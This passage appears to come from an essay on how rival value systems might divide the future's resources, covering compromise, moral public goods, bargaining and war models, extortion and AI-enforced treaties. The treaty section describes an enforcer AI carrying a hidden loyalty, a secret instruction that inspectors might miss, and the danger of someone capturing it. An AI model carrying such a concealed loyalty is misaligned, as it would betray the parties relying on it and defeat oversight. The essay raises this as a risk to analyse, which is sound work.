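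Sacred values may be a more common obstacle. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise. A religious movement that wanted one faith everywhere, and regarded a single surviving heresy as failure, would place no value on a guaranteed nine tenths of the world, so it would prefer even a small chance of total victory. But people are more willing to concede something sacred if the other side does too, so rivals may still be able to compromise through mutual concessions rather than payments.

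Sides with linear values are indifferent between gambling and dividing. Suppose one side wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything. Each would value a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third the same as the gamble. They can still gain from dividing if they need different resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side wants planets for their iron and carbon, and the other wants stars to power simulations of flourishing lives. They could exchange planets for stars, and both would do better than if they divided each equally.

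### Goods that serve two value systems

Two sides might also be able to use the same resources at once. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if some people cared only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Neither group would have chosen this hybrid good alone, but both might consider it nearly ideal.

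Groups with different values can also be compatible because they care about different places. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, even though the small group would have nearly all the resources.

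Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains from deals between two linear views that care equally about all places and times. Each view probably has a very particular idea of the best use of matter and energy, and a mixture may be far from ideal for both. Views that seem similar can be especially hard to combine. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie may have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because nothing counts as worshipping both gods.

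Even a perfect hybrid has limited benefits when there are few sides. A linear side with half of all resources already gets half the value it could possibly get, so a deal can at most double it. For sides with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of resources, a perfect hybrid would multiply their value by 1.7, 3.3 and 10 respectively. If the hybrid were only half as good as each side's ideal, the largest side would refuse, because it can get 60 per cent of its ideal alone. The middle side would then refuse too, because a hybrid made with the remaining 40 per cent of resources would be worth only 20 per cent of its ideal, and it can get 30 per cent alone.

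### How common linear values might be

Most people today want a second galaxy much less than a first, if they want one at all. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think linear values could become more common as people get richer. Someone with enough wealth can satisfy every desire that has a limit, and will spend the rest on desires that don't. Those desires might still be selfish, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself or collecting galaxies for their own sake.

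Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a further reason why even people with diminishing returns might be willing to gamble. Someone who cares about the whole universe can be almost indifferent to gambling with their own small part of it. Suppose the value they place on the universe is the square root of its total goodness. If there are already 1,000 units of goodness elsewhere, and people here control one more, a sure tenth of that unit is worth only about 0.02 per cent more than a one-in-ten chance of the whole unit.

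People with diminishing returns to resources could also become rarer among the powerful by trading away their claims to distant resources. They would rather have guaranteed resources near Earth than a larger amount farther away that aliens might already occupy. Sides with linear returns would make the opposite choice, and could end up with most of the universe through voluntary trade.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess at how this would affect altruists, though nobody has data on what people will want once they can own galaxies. If 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists might make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. This would be the case if one person in ten had linear preferences and all the altruists were among them. With N at 1,000, altruists would be 0.1 per cent of everyone but 1 per cent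 of the people competing for distant galaxies. If everyone started with equal resources, the altruists' share of those galaxies would then be about ten times their share of the population.

Present behaviour gives some reason to doubt that wealth will make people altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires' combined wealth of about $16 trillion could earn $800 billion a year after inflation. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that, though they could give much more without reducing their fortunes.

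### The number of power-holders

A rare value system can trade only if at least one of its supporters has something to offer. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses this to estimate how many people should hold power. The estimate assumes that the correct moral view is linear, and that any two power-holders differ about as much as two randomly chosen people alive today.

In its main model, a few power-holders are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with diverse kinds of flourishing beings. A few others are rivals, whose aims are also linear but incompatible with the bodhisattvas' aims. The rest are easygoers, who care mostly about the Milky Way. An auction divides up space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby stars but leave distant galaxies to the other two groups. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves a fraction B/(B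 + R) of its possible value by the bodhisattvas' standards.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 power-holders will probably include neither, so nobody uses the distant galaxies well. A million power-holders will include about 100 of each, and the bodhisattvas will get about half of those galaxies. Adding more people makes the result more predictable but doesn't raise the bodhisattvas' average share.

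Having more people also raises the risk that one of them is a destroyer, someone who would reduce the value of the future to zero, for instance by setting off a catastrophe that spread through space. The table shows the model's average results without destroyers and with one per 100,000 people.

| Power-holders | Value without destroyers | Value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
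| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

These proportions are only illustrations. Forethought puts the real frequency of bodhisattvas somewhere between one in four and one in a million, and that of destroyers between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. After averaging over such ranges, it finds that having more power-holders is better, up to about a million if there are no destroyers and up to about 10,000 if there are. It thinks a single person is rather unlikely to have the power to destroy so much.

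Power-holders might also improve one another's values by disagreeing, and most of that benefit would come from the first 10 to 100. A rare view could contain an insight that others would accept if somebody developed it properly, which favours having up to about 10,000 power-holders.

The overall estimate is that 10,000 to a million power-holders would be best. Forethought's best guess is higher than these models suggest, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The estimate also depends on how much the power-holders are assumed to differ. Ten thousand employees of one company, or members of one party, are much more alike than 10,000 people chosen at random, and might include no supporters of a rare view.

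### Goods that everyone values a little

Even if everyone has linear values and their favourite goods can't be combined, they may share a preference that each holds less strongly. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom where money does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. A noble who gives away a dollar gets only a hundredth as much satisfaction as he would from spending it on himself. But if a tax takes a dollar from each of 1,000 nobles, each gets ten times as much satisfaction as he gives up. So every noble can prefer the tax to no tax but be unwilling to give alone.

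Forethought applies this to a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values copies of himself a thousand times as much as a good that everybody values, such as a civilisation of happy people, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. Acting alone, each fills his galaxy with copies of himself. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to him, which makes him a thousand times better off.

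These people would gain nothing by gambling for everything, because each of them values a one-in-a-million chance of a million galaxies full of copies the same as one galaxy for certain. People with linear values are therefore indifferent between gambling and a division in which everyone uses their share separately, but a division followed by cooperation can be far better than either.

The benefit depends on power being widely spread. A person with a share s of all resources gains only if he values the shared good at more than s times his favourite. In the example, the shared good is worth 0.001 times the favourite and each person's share is 0.000001, so each person gains. A side with 10 per cent of all resources would agree only if the shared good were at least 10 per cent as good as its own ideal, and a side with 60 per cent only if it were at least 60 per cent as good.

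Forethought also gives an example with ten billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. Everyone wants some personal comforts, with quickly diminishing returns. Beyond that, each person values a dollar spent on copies of himself five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Personal comforts | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
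| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When ten billion people act together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, twice as much as that person needs to prefer it to copies of himself. With fewer than five billion people, the shared good would get nothing.

The result also depends on how people weigh their own wants against the shared good. Suppose 50 people own 100 units of resources, and each insists on keeping one unit for himself before spending anything on the shared good, even if everyone else cooperates. They would spend 50 units on the shared good, while a single ruler with the same preferences would spend 99. Some people may also give a fixed proportion of their income to causes regardless of what those causes achieve, as donors today often seem to do, so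 cooperation wouldn't change how much they gave.

People might also cooperate in smaller groups. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a national good at a hundredth of the value of copies of himself, and a universal good at a ten-thousandth. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists could give him ten times as much value as a worldwide agreement among ten billion people. The outcome might be a few large national projects. All of these arrangements need a way to stop people from enjoying the shared good without contributing to it, and Forethought's preferred solution is a government that can tax.

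### If every winner would come to agree

The arguments for division assume that the winner's values would differ from the losers'. If every possible winner would eventually discover the same moral truths and act on them, it would matter much less who won. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected this convergence. They accept that, if this view were right, even a global dictatorship might have a good chance of producing an excellent future.

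Convergence would reduce the stakes of a contest without making gambling more attractive than dividing. If there is an even chance that everyone will come to share the values of the side with 10 per cent and square-root returns, gambling is worth 0.55 to that side and a sure tenth is worth 0.66. The difference is half what it would be with no chance of convergence. A side with linear returns would value both options at 0.55.

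Optimists about convergence can point out that people already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and that many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have moved in the same direction in much of the world. Very capable AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and help people reflect for far longer than anyone can now. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the AI researcher known as Davidad suggests that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, beyond imitating human values. He considers this evidence for a view he held until 2012, that a mind superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality.

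Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the present agreement would last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who ultimately want different things can agree on them. Once everyone has plenty of both, those differences will matter more. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same place are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Some past agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

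They mainly argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truths may seem so strange that people would refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there aren't, nothing would lead people with different starting points to exactly the same values. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best, and on what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. A small disagreement could make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to the other.

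A capable AI wouldn't settle the matter, because its owner might not want its moral conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to how politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Even if Davidad is right about what language models understand, a ruler could tell one to serve his existing aims.

They think it more realistic to hope that some people will converge on the right values and trade with everyone else. Those people would need some power when the bargaining begins, which is less likely if a single winner has already taken over. Forethought describes one way even a lone ruler might be persuaded to fund widely shared goods. If the universe contains many similar decision-makers, the ruler could treat his own choice as evidence of theirs, and so act as though he were cooperating with them. This would work only if the ruler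 accepted that unusual way of making decisions.

### Enlarging the whole or one's own share

A side that expects a division still has to decide whether to compete for a larger share or make the total larger. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a short online essay, collects arguments for making the total larger, several quoted from Paul Christiano. One is that if everyone tries to increase their own share, their efforts largely cancel out, whereas everyone can benefit from a larger total.

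Suppose two equal sides start with 50 units each. Each can either take 5% of the total from the other or enlarge the total by 8 units. If both take, they stay at 50. If both enlarge the total, they get 58 each. If only one takes, it gets 59.4 and the other gets 48.6. Each side therefore does better by taking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Christiano says he would often cooperate in one even with no realistic hope that the other party would return the favour. He reasons that people who think alike tend to make the same choice, and he suggests that this may apply even more strongly to groups.

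In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), Christiano argued that trying to change society's long-run values wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Tomasik had earlier written an essay that recommended spreading values in many cases. In a note on his website, Reducing Suffering, he now disagrees with the parts of the essay that encourage people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, and says Christiano's response showed him that compromise has more strategic value than he had realised. He still thinks people should welcome arguments that help them discover what they care about.

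*Considerations for growing the pie* adds that other people are more willing to support a project they consider good, and that anyone who seeks power for their own group may be wrong about what is valuable. It also takes up an argument from Moorhouse and MacAskill about where effort has the most effect. They estimate that if nobody's values converge, and a person with a billionth of all power increases it a hundredfold, the future would achieve about a millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If values converge widely, and a surviving civilisation would achieve a tenth of the possible value, the person could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. They think a dedicated person could raise it by more. Someone who already led a powerful state might conclude instead that gaining more power would do more good.

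The essay allows that it may be right to spend some resources protecting one's own share. A sceptical commenter goes further and argues that the biggest winners are often people who persuade everyone else to enlarge the total while arranging to take it for themselves. He suggests preventing this with cooperatives, where an owner cannot dismiss the early workers and keep the company's long-term value, and with free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who built it.

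## Whether a division can be agreed and kept

War destroys things the winner would have liked to own. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that because of this, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that rational rivals would all prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides could fight over a prize of 100 units, the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the war would destroy 20 units. If each side values every unit equally, fighting is worth 48 units to the stronger side and 32 to the weaker one. Both would do better under any division that gives the stronger side between 48 and 68 units, a range as wide as the 20 units the war would destroy.

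These deals depend on each side's odds of winning a war, which may differ greatly from its current share of resources. If r, the exponent in the contest formula, is 2, a side with 30 per cent of all resources has only a 16 per cent chance against a united rival. With the same losses from war, the possible deals give it between 12 and 32 per cent, so it would have to bargain very well to keep its 30. A side whose odds of winning exceed its current share can also gain from a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that when the odds are known and fighting causes losses, a contented side would always rather concede enough to satisfy a dissatisfied rival than fight it, however large the concession. A peace deal therefore protects a side's starting share only if that side could have defended it in a war.

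### Bluffing, and prizes that can't be split

Rivals may fail to agree on a division because one side doesn't know the other's chance of winning. Suppose two sides contest a prize of 100 units, and war would destroy a fifth of it. The rival is either weak, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 50 per cent chance, and only the rival knows which. A weak rival would accept 24 units or more, while a strong one would hold out for 40. Offering 40 guarantees peace and leaves the first side with 60. Offering 24 leaves it with 76 if the rival is weak, but leads to a war worth 40 to it if the rival is strong. If there is a one-in-three chance that the rival is strong, the low offer is worth 64 on average, so the first side makes it and accepts a one-in-three risk of war. A strong rival can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

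Powell accepts that such uncertainty explains a lot, but he doubts that it explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Yet after a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength and determination quite well. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. *War Is in the Error Term* objects instead that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

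Some prizes can't be divided, as when two religions claim the same holy place or each insist that the state have a single official faith. Fearon thought that indivisible stakes could in principle explain a war, though he doubted that they often did. Powell replies that the sides could always draw lots, using the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the war's destruction. But if the side with a 40 per cent chance loses the draw, it still has its army, and it may fight because a war is worth 32 units to it and keeping its word is worth nothing. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, meaning that the sides can't bind themselves to a deal they would both like to make.

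### Power that is about to shift

The same inability to make binding promises can ruin a deal over a prize that is easy to divide. Suppose two sides are equally strong now, but one will soon have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. War would again destroy a fifth of everything. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 40 per cent of the total from then on. If it waits, its rival will soon be able to demand 64 per cent, leaving it with 36. A declining side that cares enough about the future would therefore fight now, even if it could have the whole prize in the meantime.

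The rising side would gladly promise its rival 45 per cent for ever to avoid this war. But once it had become stronger, it could break the promise and take more, and both sides know that. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 70 per cent, the declining side could expect 44 per cent by waiting and would stay at peace. For patient sides, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming change in the odds and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. When war destroys a fifth, the change has to exceed 25 percentage points. When it destroys only a twentieth, a change of a little over five points is enough. The change must also come quickly, because the sides can renegotiate as they go if it arrives in small steps.

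Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. The first is when striking first gives an advantage. A side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. If attacking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, and war destroys a fifth of what is being divided, no peaceful division is safe. The second is when a concession makes the recipient stronger, as giving up a mountain pass does. His examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. In a contest between value systems, the concession might be control of the schools or of the factories that make advanced chips. A side could be willing to give up that one thing but still refuse because it expects further demands that it could no longer resist.

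A side's leaders may also want a war that is bad for their side as a whole. In the first example, suppose that whoever leads the side with a 60 per cent chance of winning controls nine tenths of its resources, and its internal opposition controls the rest. The present leaders have an even chance of staying in power if they make a deal, and a 90 per cent chance if they fight and win. They would then accept only a deal that gave their side at least 79 units, but the rival would rather fight than let it have more than 68. The opposition could prevent the war by promising to look after the leaders if they lost office, but it cannot make them believe the promise. Powell describes this problem among factions inside a state, and it seems at least as likely in a religious or political movement whose leaders owe their position to the struggle.

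### When patience makes war attractive

A division between two equal sides can fail even if their strength would never change, because both must spend resources every year to stay armed. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He wrote to his secretary of state that they might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell quotes the letter to show that a leader can think deterrence will work and still wonder whether it is worth the expense.

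Garfinkel and Skaperdas modelled this choice in 2000 for a contest with a fixed end. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, model a contest that can go on indefinitely. Two equal sides compete for a prize of, say, 100 units in every period. Neither can trust the other to disarm, so each spends 10 units a period on arms. If they divide the prize equally, each is left with 40. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning. The war destroys 30 units of that period's prize and the winner takes the other 70, so each side can expect 25 units after paying for arms. The loser is eliminated, so in every later period the winner gets all 100 units and needs no arms. Before the war, each side can therefore expect an average of 50 units for each later period.

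Whether peace or war is worth more depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a unit in the next period relative to a unit now. Peace is worth 40/(1 − δ) and war is worth 25 + 50δ/(1 − δ), so war is better when δ is above 0.6.

| Discount factor | Value of armed peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 175 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 475 |

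If the two sides fight, they lose 30 units once and save 20 units in every later period, so war looks better the more they care about later periods. At a discount factor of 0.99, war would leave them better off even if it did one-off damage worth nearly 20 periods' output. If the sides can compensate each other, the threshold of 0.6 doesn't depend on who is stronger. It would be the same at odds of nine to one, as long as total spending on arms was still 20.

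Patience does more harm if the sides choose how much to spend on arms. Each side spends more when there is a longer future to win, which makes armed peace more expensive. Under McBride and Skaperdas's formula, if a side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms and war destroys 30 per cent of the current prize, war becomes the better choice at a discount factor of only one third. At that point each side spends 30 units on arms in every period.

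This reverses a familiar result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people who care about the future have more reason to cooperate because someone they cheat today can punish them tomorrow. Here the loser cannot punish anyone. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that many people in ethnic and religious conflicts do value the future highly, because they identify with the future of their group or with salvation. If patient sides tend to gain influence, the sides that remain late in a contest will be the ones with the most to gain from eliminating each other.

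The argument assumes that victory is permanent and takes few resources to maintain. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) acknowledge how much this assumption matters in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, which uses a similar model of groups fighting over a country's land. If the loser could start another war, the winner would have to stay armed, and the reason for fighting could disappear. In the example, a winner spending 20 units a period to hold down the loser would have 80 left. War would then be worth 40 a period in the long run, no more than peace, and the sides would have suffered the destruction for nothing. Suppressing a defeated creed that survives in secret could easily take that much.

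For war to be worthwhile, its damage also has to be temporary. If the war took 30 units off every later prize, no amount of patience would justify it. A one-in-five chance of the war leaving nothing for anybody would also rule it out, since an expected 50 units a period would fall to 40.

### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. In each match, a computer paired two students who competed for 100 points a round. Each chose to split the points or flip a coin for them, and if either chose to flip, they flipped. The instructions used neutral words and didn't mention war.

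If both students chose to split, each received 50 points and paid a 30-point fee every round. The fee stood for the cost of arms. If there was a toss, both paid the fee in the first round only. The winner received 100 points every round but also paid 30 for damage in the first, which left 40 for that round. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterwards. Students chose once per match, and that choice applied to every round.

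After each round, the computer continued the match with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which the students knew before choosing. Matches at these probabilities lasted one, two and four rounds on average. The continuation probability served as the discount factor, and with these fees the coin toss was the better choice on average when that probability was above one third. The experimenters collected 384 choices at each probability.

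| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from a toss | Students who chose the toss | Pairs that ended in a toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The students chose conflict more than twice as often when their match was more likely to continue. Raising the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.75 made little difference overall, but the results depended on whether the probability rose or fell during the session. When it rose, the proportion choosing conflict went from 22 to 51 to 73 per cent. When it fell, the proportions at the same three levels, from lowest probability to highest, were 35, 59 and 57 per cent. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the groups may have differed in their dislike of risk, or that starting with the longest matches may have confused people.

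Thirty-nine of the 72 students chose the toss more often at both higher probabilities than at zero, as the model predicts. Five never chose it and three always did. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52 students said they had been more likely to choose the toss as the probability rose and explained why. Two thirds of them had behaved as predicted, compared with four of the other 20. This suggests that understanding the game led people towards conflict.

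The first row of the table may matter most for anyone hoping to keep a division. People chose the toss only about a quarter of the time when it was plainly the worse option, but half the pairs ended up with one because peace required both people to choose it. If three sides each chose peace 73 per cent of the time, all three would do so in only 39 per cent of cases.

The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives roughly as the theory predicts. It can't show how often real rivals face such incentives, because the experimenters made wins permanent and disarmament impossible. The students couldn't talk, build up trust or propose an unequal split. They were weighing the chance of a few more rounds in a 75-minute session, not the interests of distant generations. Losing a toss cost them at most 75 cents, and they had no faith to defend.

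Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014) got a more hopeful result with a different design. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, people divided their effort between producing things and taking them from others. When the same people met repeatedly, they put much less effort into taking, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of early conflict. To stop, players had to leave themselves vulnerable and pass up chances to take a beaten opponent's resources. Such gestures are possible only if the loser of a fight survives it, and they are much riskier if one defeat is final.

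### Extortion

Besides threatening a war it would fight to win, a side can threaten to do something that helps nobody. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Trade leaves both parties better off by their own standards, but here Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

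Suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 90, and that Bob considers one unit spent on cruelty as bad as ten units spent well are good. If Alice threatens to spend one unit on cruelty, Bob would be willing to give her up to ten units to prevent it. She could double her share with a threat that would take only a tenth of her resources to carry out. If people often carried out such threats, even a small share of resources spent on cruelty would be enough to spoil the future by Bob's standards. If one eleventh of all resources went to cruelty and the rest were spent well, the bad would cancel out the good.

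Christiano's case, in which a side with 1 per cent threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half, is simpler because every side dreads the same thing. The larger side has 50 of the 100 units if it gives in, and keeps 99 if it refuses and the threat isn't carried out. It should therefore refuse if it thinks the probability of destruction is below 49.5 per cent. But the small side could ask for less. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it would carry out the threat, the larger side loses 9.9 units on average by refusing, and would do better by giving up any smaller amount. The small side could therefore end up with nearly 11 per cent.

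The larger side can make the same threat but gains almost nothing from it, because its rival has only one unit to lose. So threats of total destruction favour whoever holds less, and a side's final share depends on how believable its threats are and how little it minds a catastrophe. Its starting share matters mainly as something it might lose. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone carries out a threat to destroy everything, the expected shares add up to only 90 per cent instead of 100, and every side may be worse off than when it started.

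Such a threat is hard to make believable. Once the larger side has refused, the small side would lose its own last unit by destroying everything and gain nothing, so it would rather back down. It would need to bind itself in advance, perhaps with a machine that acts automatically. The larger side could likewise bind itself never to give in. If its rivals knew this, they would have no reason to threaten it, unless they wanted the destruction itself. But if both sides bound themselves before learning what the other had done, the machine would carry out the threat. Each side would therefore want to commit first, which would make careful negotiation harder.

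Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth and few people write about them publicly, partly because learning about threats may make them more likely. They worry that people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. They aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that it would be stable. A side that expected to profit from extortion would have reason to reject the law or demand payment for accepting it. The law would also have to allow some threats, because promises to retaliate against invaders protect many borders. To tell deterrence from extortion, a court needs to know which division the threat is meant to preserve, and the sides may disagree about that.

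### A treaty with its own enforcer

Binding promises between the sides would remove most of the obstacles to a division. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make such promises possible through "iron-clad contracts". They think it could also find deals that people would miss, using very few resources compared with the gains. The peace in the AI Futures Project's scenario relies on an arrangement of this kind, in which three AI systems design a fourth to uphold their division.

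Human sides might do something similar in stages. First they would agree on the terms and test a candidate AI system on thousands of imagined disputes, until everyone accepted its rulings. Each side would then inspect the system's training, its code and the chips it runs on, or build its own copy from the same instructions and check that it behaved like the original. The sides would give the system sensors in their territories and enough force to stop a violation. Finally, they would give up their own weapons.

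In the example with two equal sides, a treaty that let both disarm would raise each side's income from 40 to 50 units a period, which is better than war however patient the sides are. But the treaty needs an enforcer that can defeat either side, as well as catch it cheating. If the enforcer could only report violations and cost each side two units a period, peace would be worth 48 units a period to each. Sides with a discount factor above 0.92 would then still do better by fighting, since the winner could also stop paying for the enforcer.

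The most serious of several threats to such a treaty is a hidden loyalty. The side that knows most about AI could build a secret instruction to favour itself into the AI system, and the others might not be able to find it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably tell what an AI system is aiming for, so an inspection today would give little assurance. Several inspectors help only if they make different mistakes. Two sides that each have a one-in-five chance of missing a hidden loyalty will both miss it one time in 25 if their methods are independent, but up to one time in five if they use the same tools.

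The handover is also dangerous, because giving up weapons shifts power. Under Powell's condition, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, no single step should change either side's odds of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If AI-guided weapons made war quick and clean enough to destroy only a twentieth, the steps would have to be smaller than about five points, and the sides would need to measure each other's strength very accurately. A side that kept a secret stockpile or invented a new weapon halfway through could disrupt the handover.

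Once the handover was complete, the enforcer would be stronger than any of the sides. Anyone who captured it would control every share, so a treaty meant to preserve the division would also create a reason to seize the enforcer. The sides could reduce this danger by splitting the enforcer into parts that act only together, with each side guarding one. But any side could then disable it by withholding its part, so it might fail to act when someone broke the treaty.

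### Dividing before expansion

Distance makes a division harder to agree and to keep. Light takes years to travel between even neighbouring stars, so negotiation is slow and evidence is old when it arrives. In his essay on compromise, Tomasik considers how groups spread across space could check that the others were keeping an agreement, and he takes these delays as a reason to settle the division before expansion begins.

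Suppose a colony ten light-years away breaks a treaty. The other side can't know for ten years, and a fleet travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take another ten to get there. If the colony doubled its forces every two years, they would be about a thousand times as large by the time the fleet arrived. A threat of punishment from home would therefore be a weak deterrent, and the enforcer would have to be at the colony already. Each ship could carry a copy of the jointly built AI system, with the power to act at once.

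The side at home would still depend on reports that the colony could forge. A digital signature can prove that a message came from whoever holds the key, but the colonists might have taken the key or altered the system that holds it. The only thorough inspection would take place before departure. If it missed a flaw, every ship might carry that flaw to a different star, and a later correction could work only if the ships still accepted it.

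How much this matters depends on what the treaty covers. If defence-dominance holds, borders between star systems need little enforcement. Promises about what happens inside those borders are much harder to check. Suppose Tomasik's deep ecologists settled a planet ten light-years away after promising the animal welfarists that they would keep out any insects their large animals didn't need. The welfarists couldn't see from that distance whether the ecologists had kept their promise. A side needs such promises if it cares about suffering everywhere rather than only about its own territory.

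People may also settle for less if they agree early. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if everyone bargained now, many people might be content with the first few things they wanted, but it would take far more to satisfy them once they were very rich. But an early bargain reflects the balance of power at the time and what would happen if the talks failed. It could fix the shares of groups that happened to be strong then and leave out groups that weren't represented in the talks.

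The sides would also disagree about when to settle. A side that expected to pull ahead in AI would want to wait until its position had improved, while one that expected to fall behind would want to sign at once. If neither knew which would lead, both might welcome an equal split as insurance. But the eventual leader would then have a strong reason to abandon the split, so the agreement would not protect the other side unless the enforcer was already working before the lead appeared.

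## What the history of states, religions and languages shows

Value systems have never divided the whole world by treaty, and none has ever won all of it. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the entire world, although the largest political units have tended to get larger. But states, religions and languages have competed in many regions for thousands of years, and some of those contests ended with a single winner.

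### Half a million villages

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated how many self-governing political units existed at different times. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he put the peak at about half a million around 1500 BC, when most units were single villages. The number is now 193. His 1978 estimate had put the peak at 600,000, around 1000 BC. *More People, Fewer States*, a 2024 book, describes a smaller fall, from tens of thousands of tribes and states to a few hundred. The early figures are very rough, but the decline isn't in dispute.

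Carneiro explained the decline by comparing the Inca with the Kuikuru of central Brazil, among whom he had lived. The Kuikuru had an independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca ruled some ten million. Kuikuru farming was the more productive of the two, so good farming alone couldn't explain why states arose. Both regions also had wars, but in the Amazon forest a defeated village could move away and start again. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, surrounded by mountains, desert and sea, the losers had to stay and submit. Chiefdoms there absorbed villages, and kingdoms then absorbed chiefdoms. On this theory, war brings a region under one ruler only where the losers cannot move away.

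Critics doubt that conquest came before states. *Early State Formation* quotes a 2016 study by Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev, who found that independent villages hardly ever fought to conquer one another and concluded that wars of conquest were a result of state formation. Widdowson, in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, describes the anthropologist Robert Graber's alternative theory that growing societies split while there is empty land to move into and merge, by whatever means, once there isn't. The trend towards fewer political units is the same under either theory, but if many mergers were voluntary, the strongest fighters had less of an advantage than Carneiro supposed.

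### The largest empires

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" of states, which avoids giving Monaco the same weight as China. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Three equal sides have an effective number of 3, while sides with 60, 30 and 10 per cent have one of about 2.2. The effective number of states fell from perhaps a million before 3000 BC to 24 in 1995 when measured by land area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population.

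The table shows the share of the world's land, excluding Antarctica, that some of the largest states held at their height. It includes the Jurchen empire because that was the largest state during a period of fragmentation.

| Period | State | Share of land |
|---|---|---|
| About 3000 BC | Egypt | 0.2% |
| About 500 BC | Persia | 4% |
| 8th century | Islamic Caliphate | 8% |
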